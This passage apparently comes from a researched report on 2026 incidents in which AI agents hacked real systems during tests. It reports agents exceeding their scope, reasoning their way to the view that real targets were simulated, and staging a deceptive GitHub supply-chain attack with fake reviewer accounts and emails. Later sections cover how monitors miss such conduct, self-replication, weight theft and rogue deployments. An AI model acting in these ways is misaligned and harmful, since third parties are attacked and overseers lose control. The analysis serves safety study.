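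The third was an unreleased research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5. When it couldn't reach its simulated target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the machine had no connection with the exercise.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. The July search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed this case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

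### What the models took their targets to be

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had said in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took that as evidence that Claude believed it. Anthropic then replayed parts of the records with altered evidence and asked the models follow-up questions, and by September it had withdrawn the claim. It now attributes the attacks partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

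Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company it was attacking as real, but treated it as part of the exercise because the name matched and the network allowed access. It almost never questioned this. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests that information could largely correct this careless mistake about permission.

Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse, because early in its run it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because its systems gave the year as 2026. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier steps, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In replays with stronger signs that the internet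 was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it had a full replica. In July, Anthropic cautiously interpreted the model's decision to stop the attack as a sign that newer models behave better. But the same model continued the attack in most replays, so it may have stopped by chance in the original run.

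Anthropic was judging its own models and relied on their written reasoning, which doesn't always include everything that affects what a model does. But the September account makes the company look worse than the July one did, which is a reason to believe it. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases independently.

### Cases with less evidence

In August, OpenAI disclosed a similar accident, in which Irregular mistakenly gave OpenAI's models internet access during a test and they broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The shared name suggests that these models also mistook a real site for their target, but it doesn't show whether they realised the site was real and carried on, as Opus 4.7 did.

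In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. This doesn't show what the agent had been asked to do or whether it recognised that some files were off limits. It might have been collecting health statistics and assumed it could use any file it was able to open, or it might have recognised a restriction and gone around it.

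Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists both, along with the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among developers whose agents behaved in rogue or undesired ways. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, says that Meta's case involved its model Muse Spark and exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls. Weak controls explain how an agent could reach an outside system, but not whether it thought that system was part of its task.

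### Why the remedy depends on what the agent believed

| What the agent took the target to be | Example | Remedy most likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| Part of its task, by mistake | Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | A written list of permitted targets, and fictional names that no real company uses |
| Outside its task | Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face | Training the model to stop, and barriers that work even if it doesn't |
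| Simulated, despite good evidence that it was real | Mythos 5 and the malicious package | The same barriers, and a monitor that doesn't rely on the agent's own explanation |
| Unknown | The agent in the Medicare portal | Keeping the agent's full record and letting outsiders examine it |

Writing down an agent's scope takes little effort, and Anthropic thinks doing so would probably have kept Claude off the internet in its tests. It would do less to stop an agent that already knows the limit, as many of those that attacked Hugging Face did.

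Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic checked its current defences against the three cases it disclosed in July and found that the cyber classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning after the fact would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw only the outputs judged them better, which suggests giving a monitor the agent's actions and their results but not its reasoning. Since reasoning often reveals a plan before the agent acts on it, a developer could run one monitor of each kind.

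Isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four of Anthropic's cases, regardless of how the models interpreted the tests. An agent that needs the internet to do its job can't be isolated this way.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

On 28 July, four days after Anthropic found its first three cases, the UK's AISI discovered one of its own. Its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

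AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure everything the models could do. It did not tell the agents to avoid attacking or deceiving people online, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the range without going beyond the task.

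In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, or otherwise outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Most came from one Mythos 5 agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a website where developers share code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent chose two developers with no connection to the test because of coincidental matches in names and keywords. It submitted the code inside what looked like an ordinary bug fix, then used a second fake account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for it. It also sent the developers deceptive emails. When another user called the code malicious, the agent claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake and substituted a new version of the attack.

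The developer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone outside, but it admits that in several cases only an alert person stopped the attack.

A Mythos 5 agent in another run published its account details so that other agents on the same test could use them, and later agents did. Agents at OpenAI had started cooperating in much the same way.

AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, calls it "uncertain" how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. At one point in its reasoning, the agent concluded that the year probably was 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real". It still treated the two developers as part of the exercise. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain this behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions needed to solve the range properly.

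AISI tested the question in October by giving Mythos 5 a summary of what the agent had done so far, then either letting it continue or asking whether the next step would be harmful. AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no part in the test, but the Indian Express reports that the rate of attack did not fall. The model often agreed that attacking would do harm and then attacked, on the grounds that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. Random errors would go in both directions, so this pattern supports the charge of bias.

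These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. The two organisations replayed different attacks, and the model may explain away a sentence in a summary more easily than direct evidence from the system it is using. Either way, a developer can't rely on a warning to stop this model.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated version

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, in an isolated environment with no real targets. The environment imitated parts of the internet, including open-source projects and their maintainers. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task and then proposed an attack on something outside that task.

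GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs, and Astra in 29.2%. In a typical attack, Astra studied a piece of outside software, wrote malicious code for it and created fake identities. It made harmless contributions to gain trust and posted comments supporting its own work until the simulated reviewer accepted the code. It also used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had identified the problem.

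To complete such an attack, a model must both attempt it and have the skill to succeed. Astra is more skilled than GPT-5.6 Sol, so part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may come from Astra completing attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol would have started and failed. Skill doesn't explain the whole rise, because AISI found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the two older models.

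AISI then gave the agent stricter instructions to act only on a list of systems in its own local environment. A more explicit scope probably helps, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on the simulated internet. Punto Informatico reports that Astra justified its actions by saying that they were not dangerous or that nobody had prohibited them.

Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. Andrew would have wanted the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation to ask first. But asking only prevents harm if a person reads the request and the agent waits for an answer. Many companies will be tempted to automate approval,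 since an agent that stops to ask is slower.

The main weakness of the experiment, as AISI acknowledges, is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. That could have led it to attack more freely because nobody real would get hurt, or to hold back because it suspected a test. AISI concludes only that the model could possibly attempt this outside a simulation. It also notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards, which ordinary customers' agents would face but these agents didn't, are designed to block this behaviour.

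OpenAI's launch announcement presented Astra as much better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Socket objects that the announcement left out independent findings that weaken this claim, although OpenAI described them in the longer document it published with the model. A model can improve on most tests and still get worse on one, which in this case measured an attack on third parties.

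### From a few runs to millions

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent. They were not fully independent, because some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the true uncertainty is greater.

The average also combines models with very different rates. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have come from Mythos 5. That is 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models had no such runs among their combined 44. Even if those five were a single model, 44 runs without such an action would be compatible with a true rate as high as 6.6%.

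None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use, in which people rarely switch off an agent's safeguards, tell it to break into a network and give it a task that may be impossible. Anthropic's first search produced a much lower figure, six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That isn't a rate for ordinary use either, because it comes from hacking tests. Many of the agents may also never have had an internet connection, and the search missed at least one case. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to attack anything. Andrew hadn't told his agent to attack anything, though his is one man's account of a minor incident.

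Even a very low rate of unrequested attacks can matter if people run enough agents. Suppose each of *N* runs has a chance *q* of leaving its scope to attack something, and each such attack succeeds with probability *s*. The expected number of successful attacks is *Nqs*. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one is *1 − (1 − qs)^N*. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented example | Runs a month | Chance of leaving scope | Chance that the attack succeeds | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
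|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 63% |
| Ordinary use | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 | 2 | 86% |
| Ordinary use, with a monitor that stops 90% of successful attacks | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.2 | 18% |

Agents in ordinary use act outside their scope a thousand times less often than agents in tests, and their attacks succeed less often. They still do twice as much damage in total because there are so many more of them.

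Testing can't easily rule out a rate this low. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no attack, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow 30,000 attempts over ten million runs. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 clean runs in conditions that match real use. It could learn more from a smaller number of runs by concentrating on the situations most likely to cause trouble, such as impossible tasks, and AISI's work on Astra did something like this. But the developer has to think of those situations first, and Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

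### Why copies of one model fail together

The formula treats runs as independent, but copies of a model have the same weights, so a situation that leads one copy to attack is likely to lead the others to attack too. Anthropic replayed the GitHub incident from one point in the record, and Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13%. If 20 copies of Mythos 5 reached that point, about 17 would be expected to attack.

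AISI had seen signs of this before its own incident. On 21 July, four days before the runs began, it published a study that found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. The methods varied widely between models and included attacking systems other than the target. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, substantially influence how it cheats, and that capability alone doesn't explain it.

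Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company runs 1,000 agents a day and that each has on average a 1% chance of attacking an outside system. If the agents are independent, about ten attack every day. The company will notice quickly and can plan for roughly that number. Now suppose instead that all the agents are disposed to attack in the same unusual situation, which they all encounter on one day in a hundred. The average is still ten attacks a day, but nothing happens on 99 days and all 1,000 agents attack on the remaining one. The company could go for months without a warning. Its security team would then face a hundred times the average number of attacks, and the agents might also share what they found, as OpenAI's did.

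Real models are somewhere between these extremes. The research model stopped in one run and continued in most replays, so chance still affects how copies of the same model behave. But a long record of safe runs is weaker evidence of safety than it seems if most of those runs were similar.

The same dependence makes repairs more effective, since a change in training alters every later copy. In Anthropic's simulated replica of the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation, which this time was true, so they may behave differently on the real internet. Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it did find that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning.

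A company can also use a different model to monitor the first, since it is less likely to have the same blind spot. Models from different developers can still make the same mistake, though. In Irregular's tests, both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attacked a real organisation because it had the same name as the fictional one in the tests.

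## Whether an attack-capable model could stay out of human control

As far as anyone has shown, the unrequested attacks of 2026 ended when a run finished or somebody stopped the agents. To escape human control lastingly, a model would have to keep running where nobody could stop it. Skill at breaking into networks, stealing credentials and copying files might help, but the model would also need several things that have little to do with hacking.

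### What a model would need

An uncontrolled model still has to run on somebody's computers. It could run outside its developer's network, using stolen or openly released weights. It could also stay inside that network as a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

| Condition | Is it a cyber skill? | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| A reason to stay out of control | No | An aim that outlasts the task, or a person's instruction |
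| A copy that nobody supervises | Mostly | Taking guarded weights, unless the developer has released them |
| Computing power and money | Partly | Breaking into machines, or paying for them and passing identity checks |
| Persistence against removal | Mostly | Keeping access, or making new copies faster than people delete old ones |
| Failure of those looking for it | Partly | The model's stealth, and how well people search |

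Some routes avoid some of these conditions. An openly released model doesn't have to steal its own weights, but it is usually less capable than the best closed ones. A rogue deployment needs no money because the developer pays for the machines, but the developer can switch them off once it notices. An agent that moves only its harness elsewhere and keeps sending requests to the developer's servers still has no copy of its own weights.

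### Whether a model would have a reason

An agent with a long task does better the longer it keeps running and the more resources it has. Training a model to finish long tasks might therefore also teach it to resist shutdown. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) repeats this argument and cites an experiment with an older model, Claude 3 Opus. After researchers trained the model on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, it tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control.

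The researchers set up a specific trigger in that experiment. In December 2025, AISI said there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over machines and credentials to pass a test. Some were willing to end their own runs to help the others, which is evidence against a strong drive to survive. Agents like these would have had little reason to continue once the test was over. But an instruction to keep a service running has no end point, and an agent that pursued it as stubbornly as those agents pursued their scores could resist removal without caring about its own survival.

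A person could also supply the reason by deliberately releasing a self-copying agent, which would begin as a delegated attack, and then losing control of it as Morris lost control of his worm. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents than about a model getting out of control by itself.

### AISI's self-replication tests

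*RepliBench* (2025), AISI's set of self-replication tests, contains 86 tasks in 20 families. They cover four abilities: obtaining resources, taking model weights, copying a model onto new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. In some tasks, an agent has to pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud company. AISI runs the tests in a sandbox and simulates outside services where it can.

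In early 2025 the researchers tested five frontier models and found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the steps involved. They could start machines at cloud companies and take model weights protected by simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and build lasting deployments. Air and colleagues report that one of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored over 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. That score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works, so a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts could score over 50% (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52).

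AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models over two years on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at copying a model onto new machines and keeping access to them. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

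AISI reasons that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but that a model that can do them all might still fail to. Higher scores are therefore less reassuring, but they don't prove that a model can self-replicate. AISI doesn't appear to have published newer results of this kind, although the models it tested in 2026 were far better at attacking networks.

### Hacking and copying in one attempt

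In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, published a test of most of the sequence. They told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the copy. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. For OpenAI's models, the success rate rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

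But the Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an openly released model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than their own weights. The researchers had put Qwen's weights on the starting machine. The 81% figure therefore doesn't cover stealing Claude's weights from Anthropic, which might be the hardest part. The open models did copy their own weights, and the most successful of the four succeeded in 33% of attempts. In a separate demonstration, that model spread from one machine to three others in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

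These percentages exclude runs where the model refused. Including those runs lowers GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15% and Opus 4.6's from 81% to 73%. Refusals would hinder a person who wanted to release such an agent, but they are weak evidence about what a model would do on its own initiative.

The targets were easy. Each server had one simple flaw and no layered defences, and held a login that the agent could find once it had exploited the flaw. The researchers also told the agent where each target was, so they did not test whether it could find vulnerable servers with suitable processors. Air and colleagues think this would probably be the main obstacle on the real internet. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, a critic named O'Reilly makes a similar point about the planted flaws and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has done this in the wild with locally run language models.

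A chain of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before defenders remove it. If an attempt takes *t* hours and succeeds with probability *p*, and defenders remove a copy after *T* hours, each copy makes about *pT/t* new ones. In Palisade's tests of chains, the success rate had fallen to 6% by the third server, and copying took 30 to 60 minutes. At a 6% success rate and one hour per attempt, defenders would have to remove each copy within about 17 hours to stop the growth. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would give each copy time to make about 14 new ones.

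But the 6% applies to easy servers at known addresses. If only one attempt in a thousand worked on the real internet, each copy would make about 0.24 new copies in ten days, and the chain of copies would die out.

Air and colleagues also point out that developers have given this ability less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic has dropped it from the capability thresholds for one of its higher levels of safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects releases.

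### Moving the weights and paying for the machines

An agent with stolen payment details or access to a company's cloud account could pay to run either of the two copied Qwen models, though sceptics argue that model weights are too large to move and run unnoticed. The model that Opus 4.6 copied takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two high-end processors, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, or roughly $3,700 to $5,800 a month. The smaller model, which spread across four machines, ran on one processor at $1 to $2 an hour.

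Size alone is a modest barrier to copying a model. At one gigabit per second, 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes to transfer, and a file ten times larger takes under three hours. But if a developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold its weights to one megabit per second, the larger file would take about 110 days. The limit would inconvenience staff who need to move models, but it would give them time to notice a theft.

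Running a stolen model unnoticed is also difficult. aivancity, a French AI school, reports that experts think a well-monitored company network would probably detect large-scale copying quickly. Air and colleagues agree that large transfers and unusual processor use are visible in principle. However, organisations with many powerful processors often move models between machines for legitimate reasons, so a large transfer may look ordinary in the best places to run a copy.

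METR has been less convinced that the need for money and hardware would stop a rogue model. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of its earlier work, METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents obtaining computing power on a very large scale, and thought authorities would struggle to find and shut down well-hidden clusters. METR's researchers disagreed about whether agents with only the minimum skills would manage to acquire 10,000 top-end processors.

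The sceptics' argument therefore applies most strongly to a large fleet of copies or a copy of one of the biggest models, since either would need a lot of hardware and somebody to supply it. It applies less strongly to a small open model on one rented machine, but that copy would also be less skilled at resisting removal.

### Agents inside AI companies

A rogue deployment inside an AI company avoids most of these problems, because the weights and processors are already there. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information so that it could assess this risk. According to a Meetup notice for a talk by METR researcher Thomas Broadley, the resulting *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to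 start small rogue deployments, but could not have avoided human detection indefinitely.

David Rein, who tested Anthropic's defences from inside the company, found weaknesses that models could exploit. He also found that frontier models were "comically bad" at key parts of the process and so could not do meaningful damage for now, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). 80,000 Hours drops the word "plausibly" and states that the models have the means, motive and opportunity. That word matters most for motive, because showing that an agent could start a rogue deployment doesn't show that it would want to.

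Events at OpenAI soon afterwards fit METR's conclusion fairly well, since agents took over part of the company's infrastructure before it stopped them. But it is not very reassuring that agents cannot hide "indefinitely", because some employees had noticed these agents' unauthorised messages about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the attack still happened.

### Handing AI research to agents

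A model could also escape correction without hacking anything, if people put it in charge of correcting models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, argues that companies are moving in that direction. Developers can't guarantee that their agents are aligned, yet they give them a growing share of the research that produces the next models. A misaligned agent doing that work could influence its successor's training, or sabotage the tests meant to reveal its successor's faults. The next model would then be misaligned too, and more capable. The report calls this a "misalignment cycle".

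Anthropic reported that it had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 a week, which is at most about one transcript in a million.

This shows that Anthropic depends heavily on automated review, but not that the review fails. Fifty transcripts might be enough if the filters reliably pick out the serious cases. There is reason to doubt that they do, because Pistillo and colleagues cite recent work in which standard alignment tests could not distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

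There is less evidence for the rest of the argument. Pistillo and colleagues call their diagram of the cycle "illustrative" and give no example of a model deliberately passing misalignment to its successor. They also acknowledge that people still set the main research directions and decide which models to release. A model that leads a piece of research can't necessarily approve the result. Each company also reports its own measures, so outsiders can't easily compare the companies' progress.

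The messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another during training show how one group of agents can affect the training of others. Nobody has shown that the agents were trying to shape a future model, but their conduct could affect its training even if they weren't.

### Scoring motive, skill and evasion separately

Developers can't wait for a lasting loss of control to find out what leads to one, so Huang and colleagues tested whether the product of their scores for motive, capability and evasion could predict it. They calculated this product for 13 models from 29 tasks, which covered 13 aspects of the three qualities. They then compared the results with how often the models both completed a harmful objective and escaped detection in 400 simulated cases.

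Models with higher totals failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.54 to 0.95. For individual scenarios the correlation was 0.57, so the scores accounted for about a third of the variation. The method can help identify which models need closer examination, but it is much less reliable for predicting what a particular model will do in a given situation.

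The three parts can vary somewhat independently. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in evasion. Most models recognised their circumstances well, including monitoring, scoring 0.71 on average, but they averaged only 0.21 for sabotaging the controls. A developer that tested only whether models notice monitoring would therefore learn little about whether they act against it.

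Huang and colleagues also tried to change the parts one at a time in Qwen3.5-27B. Training the model against its worst motives reduced the failure rate from 32% to 25% with almost no loss of general ability. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect reduced the rate to 30%, and both measures together reduced it to 22%. This is good evidence that developers can work on motive and monitoring separately, but it doesn't show that multiplying the two effects is the right way to combine them, because multiplying and adding both predict a rate of about 23%.

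In the Qwen models with optional extended reasoning, turning it on increased the motive scores by 18 to 33% and generally also raised capability. A developer therefore can't assume that an upgrade meant to improve a model's skill will leave its motives unchanged.

The totals ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which Huang and colleagues consider below a substantial level. But multiplying scores below one gives a total lower than any of them, so a model that scored 0.55 on each part would also get 0.17. The total isn't a probability, and no threshold marks where control would fail.

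The motive score also covers much more than a wish to escape control. Its highest-scoring components were flattery of users and a preference for AI interests over human ones. Exploration beyond the authorised scope, which is closer to what happened in July, generally scored lower. In some simulations, the agent's instructions were to do something harmful and hide it. These cases test whether a model will follow a harmful instruction and evade a monitor, so they are weak evidence about whether it would form such an aim itself. The monitor was GPT-4.1, an older model, and the models tested were less capable than those behind the summer's attacks.

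### Whether it has already happened

Oliver Sourbut, who worked on RepliBench, distinguishes four kinds of rogue activity in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026). Sourbut wrote on 9 October that models had already broken into systems and out of containment, but that full escape and infiltration of an AI company from inside remained hypothetical. Pistillo and colleagues call the year's incidents "bounded" loss of control, meaning that people could contain them, though possibly at great cost.

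The individual cases support this. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI later stopped using the research model. AISI stopped its agents soon after noticing them, and Anthropic's intrusions ended when the test runs did. There is no sign in any of these cases that a copy of the model kept running elsewhere.

One agent showed part of the behaviour that lasting loss of control would require. When another user exposed the malicious code it had submitted in AISI's test, the agent considered adopting a new identity to continue, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. It appears to have considered this in order to complete its task. None of the agents in these incidents is known to have obtained a copy of its own weights.

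No public evidence shows that any 2026 incident involved lasting loss of control, but people would be least likely to hear about an escape that succeeded. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what models can do. Anthropic took more than six months to find its January intrusion, even though it had the transcripts, and it would have no transcripts from a copy running on somebody else's machines. A large number of escaped agents would probably have been noticed by now because of their processor use or attacks, but a single small copy that did very little could easily have been missed.

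## The release of GPT-6 Astra as a model of Critical cyber capability

Less than four weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company announced that a model still in development might be able to attack well-defended systems by itself. It released the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, after deciding that the safeguards were good enough.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI follows its own Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023, which sorts models by their ability to cause severe harm. Critical is the top level for cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, and a model reaches the level by meeting either one:

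- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a complete attack on a hardened target, using new strategies, when somebody gives it only a broad goal.

A model that is excellent at breaking software but poor at moving through networks therefore still counts as Critical.

OpenAI can release a Critical model, but it must have stronger safeguards in place, including during development. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, staff describe the safeguards in an internal report, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Outside testers supply evidence but do not make the decision, and the public sees only a summary of the internal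 report.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also strengthened protection of the model's weights and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training.

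OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. The best evidence came from tests on a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but no hints about where to look. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

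Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, though its training data may have included some of those flaws. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra found and exploited two zero-days during that test.

The condition requires "many" targets, and a browser and an operating system are only two, so OpenAI had to judge whether the condition was met. It chose the stricter classification, and AISI's Zero Energy results later supported that choice.

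OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited number of organisations, and paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers were to get it within days, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. OpenAI sold the model widely but held back its most dangerous functions, whereas Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public.

### Safeguards on users

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests. In a test using cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick models into helping, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers also monitor the conversation and, in higher-risk uses, the model's internal activity. If they detect something suspicious, a second model checks the answer and can block it. OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account's activity, because an attacker can divide an operation into requests that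 each look harmless, as the 2025 espionage group did with Claude. Accounts that seem risky get a version of Astra that refuses more requests.

Four private firms tested these defences and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI has taken measures against those, but outsiders will probably find more.

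Defenders can apply for fewer restrictions through the Daybreak Blue programme. Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals must verify their identity and secure their accounts. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real and usable. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For authorised attacks meant to test a system's defences, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. On a separate test of advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5%, even with Daybreak Blue.

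These restrictions also hinder defenders outside the programme, as similar ones hindered Hugging Face in July. Before the release, OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would obstruct more legitimate work than it wanted.

### Safeguards on the model

These safeguards do little about an agent that leaves its scope on its own. Vetting establishes who the user is, and refusal training deals with what the user asks for, but in July the user was OpenAI and the request was for a legitimate test.

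OpenAI says retrospective testing suggests that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That may be true, but the company has to switch off many of those safeguards to find out how dangerous each new model is. In its safety plan for Astra, OpenAI treats harmful action by the model itself as a path to severe harm separate from misuse, and says this risk also applies during internal development.

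| Measure | Effect on a malicious user | Effect on an agent that leaves its scope | Use in internal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Strong | Weak, since nobody has asked for an attack | Developers may test versions without it |
| Misuse classifiers | Strong | Some, if they recognise the agent's actions as an attack | Often switched off |
| Vetted access | Strong | None | Irrelevant, since the developer is the user |
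| Alignment training | Some | Strong if it works | Stays in the model |
| Misalignment monitoring | Weak | Strong if somebody responds in time | All Astra work with tools |
| Network isolation | None | Strong | Yes, though customers' agents often need the internet |

OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment at several stages of training, for instance by penalising cheating and unauthorised actions more consistently. In one test of the result, based on the July attack, agents worked on the hardest ExploitGym problems while a second flag was in a nearby service they had no permission to attack. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to imitate this test.

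| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the service outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused unintended harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

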